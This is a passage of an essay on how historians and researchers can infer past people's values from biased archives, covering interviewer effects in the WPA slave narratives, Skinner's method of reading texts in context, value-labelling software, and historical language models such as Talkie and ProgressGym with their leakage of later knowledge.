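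The method could be adapted to the mill workers by treating each letter writer, rather than each letter, as a species, because a private letter usually exists in one copy. Suppose the researcher's 300 letters came from 200 people, of whom 140 appear once and 40 appear twice. The formula then gives an estimate of about 244 more writers whose letters are missing. However, it assumes that sightings are independent, and someone who has seen one letter in print may well send another. Even a perfect estimate would cover only workers who had some chance of appearing in the archive, which excludes those who could not write, and it would not show what any of the missing people wanted.

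### Words that someone else wrote down

Many people who could not write appear in records because someone with power over them questioned them and wrote down the answers. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, interviewed formerly enslaved Americans, most of them very old and very poor. Most of the interviewers were white, and some came from families that had owned slaves. The Library of Congress essay *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* summarises what historians have learned about how this affected the answers.

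The historian Paul Escott compared interviews by white and Black interviewers, including some that Fisk University had collected earlier.

| What the formerly enslaved people said | To white interviewers | To Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Their food had been good | 72% | 46% |
| They held unfavourable attitudes towards their former masters | 26% | 39% |

Nobody assigned the interviewers at random, so some of the gap could reflect where or when the interviews took place. But other evidence also suggests that the interviewer's race affected what people said. *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (2018) used software to sort the interviews by topic, and found that people talked much more about whipping and slave patrols to Black interviewers. It then used the topics to predict the interviewer's race where the record did not give it.

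*Who Is the Interviewer?*, on the teaching site History Matters, prints two conflicting interviews with Susan Hamlin, a former slave in South Carolina, one by a white interviewer and one by a Black interviewer. Notes on the white interviewer's version, in the site's *Interview with Ex-Slave*, point out a leading question and a misunderstanding that may have shaped her answers. The notes also question how she could describe in such detail what a master said and did at a sale if her own master never sold anyone.

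The distortion continued in editing. According to Hampton, in *‘Lawdy! I was sho’ happy when I was a slave!’*, typescripts in the Mississippi archives show heavy and manipulative editing before publication. The Library of Congress notes that most of the material editors removed from the Texas interviews offended white ideas about how Black and white people should behave towards each other.

The historian John Blassingame left the interviews out of his book *The Slave Community* because he feared they would produce "a simplistic and distorted view of the plantation". His worry was reasonable. In the 1990s, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans taught a community college course in North Carolina that cited these interviews to claim that 70% of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. A preference-learning system that took every answer at face value would make the same mistake, and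 more interviews of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Discarding the interviews would also be a mistake, since they are among the few sources in which enslaved people describe slavery themselves. The interviewer's race affected some answers more than others. Herman Lantz found no sign that it affected how people reported their family relationships. A researcher can therefore test each question separately and keep the answers that don't differ with the interviewer's race. Where they do differ, the answers given to Black interviewers are probably closer to the truth, but that doesn't make 46% the true figure for good food, because those interviews still took place some seventy years after emancipation, with people who had mostly been children under slavery.

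The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg tried to solve a similar problem with the records of the Inquisition, whose clerks wrote down what frightened peasants said under questioning. In *The Night Battles* (1966), he studied people in north-eastern Italy who told inquisitors that their spirits went out at night to fight witches and save the harvest. This baffled the inquisitors, who had expected ordinary witchcraft. They kept pressing, and over the following decades people with the same beliefs began to confess to the witches' gatherings the inquisitors had expected. The early answers are better evidence of what the peasants believed, because the inquisitors could hardly have suggested something that baffled them.

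Suppose an official asks a weaver at the mill about her hours while her manager listens. If she is content, she will say so 90% of the time. If she is unhappy, fear will still make her claim to be content 60% of the time. If the odds are even beforehand, hearing that she is content raises the chance that she is to only 60%, while a complaint raises the chance that she is unhappy to 80%. Words that go against the pressure on the speaker deserve more weight, provided that the researcher has correctly judged which way the pressure ran. A campaigner collecting grievances would have pushed her toward complaining.

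### How far up the ladder a claim can go

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that historical language models reproduce the structure of surviving archives, not the minds of past people. It proposes a "validity ladder" that rises from claims about texts to claims about public discussion and then to claims about populations, with additional evidence needed at each step.

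"Two thirds of the mill workers' letters in this archive favour A" is a claim about texts. To support it, the researcher needs correct dates, accurate transcriptions and a search that can find badly scanned letters. "Workers who argued about hours in public mostly favoured A" is a claim about public discussion, so the archive must also resemble the press of the time, and the researcher should look at petitions and reports of meetings. "Most mill workers favoured A" is a claim about a population. It needs evidence about workers who never wrote to anyone, such as a ballot in which a whole mill took part. More letters from the same sort of writer, however many, would not provide it. If someone asks a historical language model what mill workers wanted, the answer may sound like a claim about the population when it rests only on texts.

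How far up the ladder a project needs to go depends on its purpose. To learn what the weaver herself claimed, it needs only a genuine and complete letter, but to find shared values it needs to reach the top. Tracing change also requires similar gaps in the surviving record for both periods. British newspapers are a poor place to start because the digitised proportion of titles falls almost continuously from about 1860.

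A reviewer of such a project should ask to see:

1. The exact version of every collection it used, what proportion of the original material each one covers, and how anyone knows.
2. For each kind of record, who wrote it down, who edited it, and what the speaker stood to gain or lose by each answer.
3. A sample of transcriptions that someone has checked against the page images, with separate error rates for cheap newspapers and for the groups the project is about.
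4. An estimate of what has been lost, if the material allows one, and a description of the people whom the estimate cannot cover.
5. The results for each question, split by who recorded the answers.
6. At least one source from different hands, such as workers' petitions to set beside the letters that editors chose.
7. The main conclusion in one sentence, with its place on the ladder and the evidence for every step up to it. If the evidence for a step is missing, the project should make the weaker claim.

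## Reading a text in its author's terms

Suppose a researcher has confirmed that the weaver's letter is genuine, complete and correctly transcribed. On its own, her remark that no wage makes up for her lost evenings suggests she would trade pay for time (reading A). But suppose the mill's owner had written to the same newspaper a week earlier, offering a bonus to anyone who would work a thirteenth hour, and she was refusing that offer. Her reply would show that she wouldn't work longer for extra pay, but not whether she would accept lower pay for shorter hours. A worker who wanted shorter hours only at the same pay (reading B) could have written the same words.

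The historian Quentin Skinner argued in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) that readers must work out what an author could have intended to communicate to their audience at the time of writing. Historians still argue about the essay, most recently in Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* (2026), a collection devoted to it.

### Errors of hindsight

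Skinner mainly attacked historians who read old books as if one of their own contemporaries had written them. He called four of their habits "mythologies", and Asard's *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* explains each one.

The mythology of doctrines is the expectation that every major writer had a view on every standard topic. Historians who expect this treat a stray remark as a theory, or criticize the writer for leaving the topic out. Skinner's reply to that criticism was that "failing presupposes trying". A system that has to score every author on a fixed list of values makes a similar mistake, because it will score a weaver on love of adventure whether or not she ever thought about it.

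The mythology of coherence is the habit of reading writers as more consistent than they were. John Locke defended a markedly authoritarian position in his earliest political works. Historians who simply call him a liberal describe views he held in his fifties and would have rejected in his thirties. If a model fitted one set of values to everything Locke wrote, the result might not describe him at any age.

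Historians commit the mythology of prolepsis when they treat a work's later importance as if the author had intended it. For example, Locke's theory of signs may resemble George Berkeley's later metaphysics, but Locke can hardly have been trying to anticipate it. In the mythology of parochialism, a reader notices that two passages look alike and wrongly concludes that one author was referring to the other's work or had learned from it.

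### What the author was doing

For his own method, Skinner borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking. If a policeman tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin, the skater could understand every word and still not realise it was a warning. Austin called this aspect of an utterance its illocutionary force. It differs from both the meaning of the words and their effect, since the same warning might frighten the skater or merely annoy him.

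In *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, collected in 2002, Skinner described how to recover this force. The reader first establishes what the words meant, then looks for the argument the author was joining. Skinner's example is Machiavelli's claim that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. If most political writers of the time agreed, Machiavelli was repeating a commonplace. If they had once agreed but no longer did, he may have been reminding them of it. If hardly anyone agreed, he was attacking accepted opinion. An unpopular claim that Machiavelli went out of his way to defend is better evidence of what he in particular cared about than a commonplace he repeated.

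Martin Hollis, another philosopher, objected that this shows only that the intention fits, not that the author had it. Skinner suggests assuming that the author acted intentionally, then checking whether they had the beliefs that the intention requires, whether they had a motive, and whether their other statements fit. For the weaver, a researcher would ask whether she had seen the owner's letter, whether the mill paid her by the hour or by the piece, and whether she had signed a petition for shorter hours at unchanged wages.

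Her signature would be good evidence for reading B. It would be stronger evidence if the petition dated from the same spring rather than twenty years later, because Skinner's check relies only on people being roughly consistent at any given time, not throughout their lives.

### An imagined objection

Skinner's 1969 essay also contains a test for readings, which *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) quotes in full. Under this test, nobody can have meant something that they "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what they meant. Since a dead author cannot object, the interpreter imagines showing them the reading and drops it if they would reject it even after a patient explanation.

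The simulation is useful for ruling out readings. For example, it rules out reading the weaver's letter as an early contribution to the debate about the four-day week, because she could not have meant to join a debate that did not yet exist. Readings A and B both pass, because both describe wishes that a mill worker of 1845 could easily have recognised as her own.

An imagined objection also supplies no new evidence. Unlike a living author, the imagined weaver knows nothing that the interpreter doesn't. Someone who is 75% sure of reading A and imagines her agreeing should still be 75% sure. The exercise helps when it prompts the interpreter to look for evidence they had not thought to consult, such as the owner's letter.

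Much depends on how much the imagined author is allowed to learn. In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Richard Rorty took up Skinner's test and compared the historical Aristotle with an "ideally reasonable and educated" Aristotle who has caught up on everything since. The educated one might agree that he had been wrong to believe in real essences, the fixed natures that he thought made things what they are. Rorty thought imagined conversations with either Aristotle were worthwhile, as long as nobody confuses the two. He expected historians to agree eventually on what the historical Aristotle would have said, but not on what the educated one would say, because followers of different modern philosophers would each give a dead thinker a different education. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition has the same weakness.

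The test is least reliable when authors are wrong about themselves. In *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, Keane (1988) complains that Skinner treats authors as the best judges of their own meaning, although psychoanalysis suggests that people often express things they are unaware of. Suppose the mill's owner writes that long hours keep his workers out of the public house, but his account books show that he lengthened the day only when orders rose. He might sincerely deny until his death that money had anything to do with it. An interpreter who let him veto the financial explanation would probably be rejecting the right one.

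Skinner can reply that he distinguishes an author's intentions from their motives. The owner intended to defend the twelve-hour day on moral grounds and would accept that description. His motive for defending it is a separate matter. This is a fair defence of the test as a way to interpret letters, but preference learning is supposed to find out what people want, and motives are a large part of that.

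Without the author's veto, an interpreter can take every denial as a further symptom of ideology, which makes objections impossible even from the living. C. B. Macpherson, writing in 1962, interpreted early modern political theory largely as a moral justification of capitalism. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, says that such approaches treated authors' intentions as mere reflexes of economic structures, and argues that Skinner's later work blurs intentions and motives in much the same way. To overrule the owner, a researcher needs evidence from outside his letter, such as the account books.

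### The reader's own beliefs

Interpreters also bring their own beliefs to a text. Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that this is unavoidable, because a reader with no preconceptions could not make sense of anything. He thought understanding happens when the reader's outlook meets the author's, and called this a fusion of horizons. Keane uses the idea against Skinner, accusing him of wanting a historian "with innocent eyes", and concludes that each age has to interpret a text in its own way.

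Skinner and Gadamer are closer than this suggests. Skinner conceded in 1969 that nobody can study a writer without some expectation of what the writer must have been saying, and he denies that his method requires anyone to put themselves in the author's place. Gadamer expected readers to correct their assumptions against the text. If Gadamer was right, a dataset of readings should record who made each one and when, since competent readers a century apart may disagree without either being careless. But a reading can still be wrong about a date or a word.

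One useful preconception is Donald Davidson's principle of charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right. Davidson argued for it in the 1970s because nobody can work out what people mean without also working out what they believe. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl", he probably uses the word differently rather than having mistaken one two-masted boat for another. A listener can tell only by assuming that he sees roughly what they see, because without some such assumption they could give almost any sentence almost any meaning.

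In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative to the principle of charity. Under it, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own are. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who applied charity crudely would take Paul to be saying something true about the man in the garden. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter can take Paul to be wrong about the man he can see, since anyone in his position might have made the same mistake.

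Charitable interpretation can easily attribute modern views to a past author. In *Defender of the Peace* (1324), Marsilius of Padua compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of a sovereign people. Most modern readers believe that political freedom depends on separating those powers. If they interpret Marsilius as being right, they will see him as an early defender of the separation of powers, and scholars did debate whether he had founded the doctrine. Skinner calls the debate meaningless. The doctrine grew out of the idea that Rome lost its liberty by concentrating power in one authority, an idea writers first suggested some two centuries after Marsilius died. His passage comes from Aristotle's *Politics* and does not concern political freedom.

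An interpreter who followed Grandy would ask what a reader of Aristotle in 1324, with no knowledge of the American constitution, would have been likely to think. Davidson could fairly object that charity applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole, not to each sentence, but the pull towards agreement is still strongest on moral questions, where modern readers are surest that they are right. For example, when the weaver claims that Irish newcomers had asked for the long hours, a charitable reader might decide that she was really criticising the owner's hiring policy, while a reader using Grandy's principle of humanity could accept that she believed a false rumour.

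### Three misreadings

A change in a word's meaning is hard to detect when the modern meaning also makes sense. The full title of Charles Darwin's 1859 book is *On the Origin of Species by Means of Natural Selection, or the Preservation of Favoured Races in the Struggle for Life*. Naturalists of the time used "race" for any hereditary variety, and the first chapter discusses "the several races, for instance, of the cabbage". Critics who quote the second half of the title as proof that the book ranks human races, as they often do, are misreading it. The book has very little about people. *The Descent of Man* (1871) does rank human peoples, so correcting this mistake does not clear Darwin of prejudice.

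The word "manufacturer" has also changed meaning. When Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a master advances the manufacturer's wages, he meant the workman's wages. By the 1840s the word usually meant the mill owner, so a careless reader of older texts could attribute workers' complaints to their employers.

Software can help to find words whose meanings have changed. In 2016, William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky showed that these shifts can be detected by computing, decade by decade, which words appear in similar contexts. "Broadcast", for instance, was once used in contexts similar to those of "sow" and "seed", and later in contexts similar to those of "radio". Readers can use this method to identify words that need care, but not to settle what an author meant by a word in a particular sentence, a problem that judges also face with old statutes.

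Irony can mislead readers even when every word is clear. In December 1702 Daniel Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, which called for the suppression, and preferably the execution, of Protestants who would not conform to the Church of England. Some supporters of the Church applauded. Defoe was himself a Dissenter and was ridiculing their intolerance. As Skinner points out, nobody could misunderstand what the pamphlet proposed, but it was hard to see that Defoe did not mean it.

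Readers who applied Skinner's check on motives would have caught the mistake once they knew the author's name, since Defoe had no reason to recommend his own death. Defoe was also alive to object, and he published an explanation in 1703, but the authorities still convicted him of seditious libel and put him in the pillory.

Censorship gives authors a reason to hide what they mean. Lenin wrote *Imperialism* in 1916 for legal publication in Russia, under the tsar's censors. In one passage he imagines a Japanese man who condemns the American annexation of the Philippines, and asks who would believe the man unless he also opposed Japan's annexation of Korea. A literal reader would take this as an opinion about East Asia. After the tsar fell, Lenin explained in a new preface that the censors had forced him to write about Japan, and that readers should substitute Russia for Japan, and Finland,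 Poland and other subject regions for Korea.

Few censored authors get to add such a preface. Without one, an interpreter can find out what the law prohibited and compare the text with the author's private letters or work published abroad. This evidence is essential, because a reader willing to assume a hidden message can find one in any text.

### Software that labels values

Researchers studying thousands of letters cannot do all this for each one, so they may turn to software. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) built two tools, described in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*. One predicts whether a passage supports a statement of a value, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 0.97 on a test set designed for this task, where 1 would be perfect agreement with human labels. On two sets of tweets it scored 0.78 and 0.71.

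The other tool needs no list of values in advance. It reads a paragraph and writes down the observations, evaluations and agendas it detects, such as the agenda that mothers should feed their newborns colostrum, the first breast milk. Friedman and colleagues trained it on 480 paragraphs annotated by people, from sources such as news articles, social media and interviews. Two judges compared its output with human work on a held-out set of only 32 paragraphs, without knowing which was which, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. However, one human annotator produced better agendas than the machines.

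These results show that the software can do roughly what annotators do with a modern paragraph. It does not have the rest of the document or the owner's letter from the week before, so it lacks the context that Skinner considers most important. The software is also meant to record whether the author or someone else in the passage holds each view. That should help with quotations, but it may not help with Defoe, whose own narrator calls for the executions.

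One of the team's applications, which used interviews with mothers in India, raises a similar problem. Researchers asked the mothers why a woman might choose to feed a newborn colostrum or cow's milk. In the cow's milk interviews, the software found the view that colostrum is "dirty". But a mother who says this to explain other women's choices may not believe it herself.

Human annotators may not agree on which values a text expresses. For *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label 50 short comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices in a survey on energy policy. The annotators picked from 54 values, which the researchers grouped into 20. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.0144 for values, barely above chance, and 0.514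 for the topic of each comment.

The study was small, with five annotators and 50 comments, and kappa can understate agreement when some labels are rare. But the comments were recent, and letters from the 1840s are unlikely to be easier to interpret. Dobrinoiu and colleagues model the disagreement. They gave a small language model ten examples of how each annotator had labelled sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, and its average score for predicting that person's value labels rose from about 0.22 to 0.35. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still be predicting what an annotator sees in a comment, which may differ from what the resident meant.

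Friedman and colleagues warn users not to attribute the extracted values to a text's author, and describe them as "plausible value implications". They also rule out using the software to judge or classify individuals, because they never validated it for that. A label such as "values time over money" on a single letter is therefore a possible reading for someone to check against the argument the weaver was joining.

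Software trained on modern text will probably mislabel older letters more often, because more of their words have changed meaning. A researcher who plots the labels by decade could therefore mistake a change in English for a change in what people valued. To guard against this, people who know the language of each period should check a sample of labels from every decade.

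## Asking a language model to answer for the past

We can't tell from the weaver's letter whether she would have accepted lower pay for shorter hours. A researcher can get an answer from a language model, even one in the voice of an 1840s mill worker. The researcher can prompt a current model to write as someone from the period, train a current model further on old text (fine-tuning), or train a new model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Later knowledge can get into the answer with all three methods.

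### Three ways to imitate a period

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried three methods on books from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, part of a passage and its date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They fine-tuned a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations. They also trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books published between 1880 and 1914. To date the results, they used a separate program they had trained to estimate when a text was published.

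The program placed most of GPT-4o's continuations around the twenty-first century. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their estimated dates and those of the genuine passages was 0.31, where 0 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.35 when GPT-4o was given twenty examples of period prose instead of one. The divergence was only 0.002 for the fine-tuned model and 0.006 for GPT-1914.

A harder test used subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many writers then took for a fungal disease. Experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a period book. They chose the book's answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of two prompted models 14% of the time. If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from the book's, the experts would have chosen both equally often. Fine-tuning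 on a couple of hundred passages had taught the model how people wrote in 1910 but had not erased what it had learned from the web.

GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than GPT-4o, but Underwood and colleagues considered training from scratch the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Developers who have since trained larger models this way have found it hard to keep anachronisms out.

### How later knowledge gets in

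One of the largest of these models is Talkie-1930, the chatbot that Polay and colleagues criticised. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented it that April in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1931 text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries.

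Luo and colleagues filtered these books by date, but the catalogue sometimes dates a journal volume by the year the journal began. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 therefore passed the filter, and TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a newer model on Classical Chinese. It had a worse problem, because the open collections of old Chinese texts have no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model was supposed to have no information from after 1840, but it continued a list of emperors' reigns with one that began in 1851. Liu re-dated the books and trained a new model, then found at least four books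 from after 1840 still in the collection. None of Liu's tests of the model itself had revealed them, so a model can pass such tests and still have been trained on text from after its cutoff.

Later values can also enter after the main training. A model trained only on old books continues whatever text it receives, so developers give it a second round of training, called post-training, to make it answer questions. There are no chatbot conversations from 1930 to use as examples. According to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, Talkie's developers instead took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. They then had another language model judge Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie towards the ones it rated higher. This could shift the answers towards present-day values without introducing any later facts. For example, if the judge tends to rate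 mild, balanced opinions higher, Talkie will learn to express them.

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this. They accepted an answer as a training example only if every word in it came from a pre-1913 source passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But a current model, Claude, wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and a language model ranked the candidate answers.

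They then tested several historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and some accurate detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. For events after the cutoff, neither model exceeded 0.1%. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, both stayed below 1%.

These leakage rates are less reassuring than they look, because a model that can recall only 6% of the events it should know about would also fail to reveal most of what had leaked in. Some later knowledge did leak into Talkie, which could name the US president in 1936. Luo and colleagues add that later social values would be harder to detect than later facts. Leaked values would also do more damage than leaked facts to an attempt to learn what people valued.

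### How well the imitations work

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents the most thorough test so far, a set of 866 questions from 187 English texts of 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, letters, trial records and schoolbooks, and each question specifies a context. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu's real answer was that Indians had led the way, well before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. Giving Macaulay the credit, as a British government report did in 1882, would be authentic for the period but wrong for Basu.

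Underwood and colleagues score the models in two ways. The first checks whether a model gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong ones, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. In the second, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, a Claude model judges whether that answer is at least as good as the genuine one. For the other 346, Claude compares it with several genuine and false answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a score. Genuine passages average 90 out of 100 on this scale.

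The two methods produced very different rankings. On the first, the version of Talkie without post-training came top. It preferred the genuine answer on 39.5% of the questions about missing text, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times its size. Modern models often rated the genuine answers as improbable because of their old-fashioned style. When the models wrote their own answers, Talkie fell far behind:

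| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing a new passage | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The 2025 pessimism about prompting is therefore out of date, at least for style. If someone asks GPT-6 for a passage from 1884, a program that estimates when texts were written will usually date it to within four years of 1884. The models also use the context they receive. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the contexts, so that GPT-5.4 answered each question as the wrong sort of person, its score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

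But even the best new passages scored well below 90. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate the differences between past and present. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become implausibly pious. These exaggerations make the past look too different from the present, while modern values that leak into the models' answers make it look too similar. Someone tracing how values change has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

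The models were better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Underwood and colleagues showed each model its own answers that had scored less than half marks, each next to the genuine answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably because a judge needs to spot only one flaw and has a real passage for comparison, whereas a writer must get the facts, opinions and style right together. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate how well a model can speak for the past. The models' skill as judges also can't help much with the weaver, since nobody has her real answer to compare with the imitation.

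### ProgressGym's nine centuries

*Chronologic* tests models against particular writers. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used models to stand in for the people of whole centuries. They wanted to prevent value lock-in, the danger that AI systems will entrench the values of the time they were trained. If everyone in 1800 had relied on an assistant trained on the opinions of the day, it might have delayed the abolition of slavery. They planned to learn from history how values change, so that an AI system could keep up with those changes or even anticipate them.

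Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, divided it by century and used each part to make two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and converted its answers into 19 numbers. They measured how close two models' values are by the cosine similarity between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions.

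In each of three tasks, an AI system moves through the centuries in order. In PG-Follow, it learns from the answers of each century's model and has to match that century's values. PG-Predict also rewards it for matching the values of centuries it has not yet seen. In PG-Coevolve, the stand-in for humans trains on the AI's answers as well as on those of the next century's model, and the score depends on whether the stand-in's values still change as values did historically.

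Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods retrain the AI on each century's answers as they arrive, while "extrapolative" methods extend the trend in those answers. If the preferred answer to a question moved from −1 to +1 between two centuries, a straight line would put it at +3 in the next, and the AI would train on that preference three times.

A lifelong method, which keeps up with changes but doesn't forecast them, got the best scores on both PG-Follow (7.03 out of 8) and PG-Predict (31.7 out of 45), even though PG-Predict tests forecasting. On PG-Coevolve, an extrapolative method came first with 39.0 out of 45, slightly ahead of a lifelong one with 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they ran the experiments only on the smaller models.

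The scores measure how closely an AI can match the century models, which may not resemble the people of those centuries. One problem is that most of the text is legal and administrative. Qiu and colleagues drew 1,752,484 of their 1,829,154 documents, or 96%, from the Pile of Law, which also includes letters from the founders of the United States. The Pile of Law's share is smaller by length, because its documents average 15,146 characters while the books from Project Gutenberg average more than 300,000. Multiplying the number of documents in each source by their average length gives the Pile of Law 26.5 billion of 38.7 billion characters, or about 69%.

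The legal collection begins in 1710, so it makes up none of the text before that date and must make up more than 69% of the text after it. Qiu and colleagues found that religion became much less prominent after the seventeenth century, and they link this to the Enlightenment. They may be right, but the legal documents also begin at about that time, and legal documents probably discuss religion less than books do in any century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that changes in the mix of sources could bias their results.

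Another problem is that the models are partly modern. Each is a copy of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, with further training on one century's text. Before that training, another current model, Mistral-7B, cleaned up the text and was instructed to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. One of the samples that Qiu and colleagues print is dated 1269 but opens with a transcriber's note about italics. When they asked their thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it generated the reply "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This sounds more like a modern encyclopedia describing medieval beliefs than like a medieval subject.

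On some moral questions, the century models barely differ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the nine models might well agree simply because they are all copies of Llama 3. Their agreement would also make PG-Follow easier, because an AI that never changed could stay close to all nine. The published results include no unchanging AI for comparison. Qiu and colleagues concede that the models seem limited in their ability to reflect historical trends.

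These models therefore cannot support a statement such as "people in the nineteenth century valued authority". They show at most how Llama 3 answers after further training on modernised text, much of which may be legal writing. Its answers are weak evidence of what the century's judges valued, and even weaker evidence for its mill workers.

More recent work on lock-in avoids forecasting moral change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) calls ProgressGym the closest earlier work, but proposes a system that adapts after values change. The system learns a few basic reward functions and describes each person as a mixture of them. A jury of these personal models votes on what the AI should say. When values shift, developers ask new people a few questions and estimate only their mixtures, which takes far fewer resources than retraining everything.

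Freedman tests the system on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The sixteenth-century group is 75% traditionalists, who care a great deal about authority and purity, and 25% reformists. Freedman assumed these proportions, so the test can show whether the system tracks a known change, but not what people valued in the 1500s. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also use mathematical models and simulation, and warn of lock-in when alignment methods do not adapt. Freedman's method adapts by asking people again, which is possible only while they are alive.

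### Changing the reputation of the dead

Historical models can also affect what living people think of the dead. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted the model's answers on four contested subjects, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

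People tend to believe that morality has declined, although decades of surveys give little support for this. Before one group talked to Talkie and the other to GPT-5.5, both rated people a century ago above people today. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66. They hardly changed their rating of people today, so the perceived decline vanished. In the GPT-5.5 group, the average rating of people a century ago fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

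Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for experiments of this kind:

1. Historical grounding: researchers must report which texts the model's picture of the period rests on, and check its opinions against other evidence from the time.
2. Temporal integrity: they must show that nothing later has leaked into any part of the system, including its prompts and filters.
3. Interaction specification: they must record what participants encountered and how they chose it, since a careless choice of questions could create the contrast that the study then reports.
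4. Comparative attribution: they must measure how the two models differ apart from their cutoff dates, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

Their own experiment only partly meets these requirements, as they largely admit. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind of model they had. The pool of twelve subjects included interracial marriage and homosexuality, and the models took opposite sides on ten of them. Participants therefore rated the kindness and honesty of the past after seeing it on the subjects where it differs most from the present.

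The check on the model's opinions is also weak. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority view in old Gallup polls on five subjects out of eight, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. Even the earliest of these polls took place several years after Talkie's cutoff.

The experiment showed that talking to Talkie can lower people's opinion of the past, at least for a few minutes. Whether the lower opinion is fairer depends on how well Talkie represents the people of 1930, and almost nobody who was an adult then is alive to dispute how it represents them.

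### Models as simulated participants

Some behavioural scientists hope to go further and study the models in place of the dead. In a 2024 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Varnum, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed using historical models as simulated participants in psychological research. Underwood and colleagues quote them as hoping to capture the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training texts.

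Researchers cannot get answers to new questions from an archive, or rerun history with one thing changed. Language models are attractive because researchers could at least try to do these things with them. Underwood and colleagues suggested in 2025 that someone might train models with and without the work of a particular group of writers, such as the "New Woman" novelists of the late nineteenth century, to see how those writers affected opinions about marriage.

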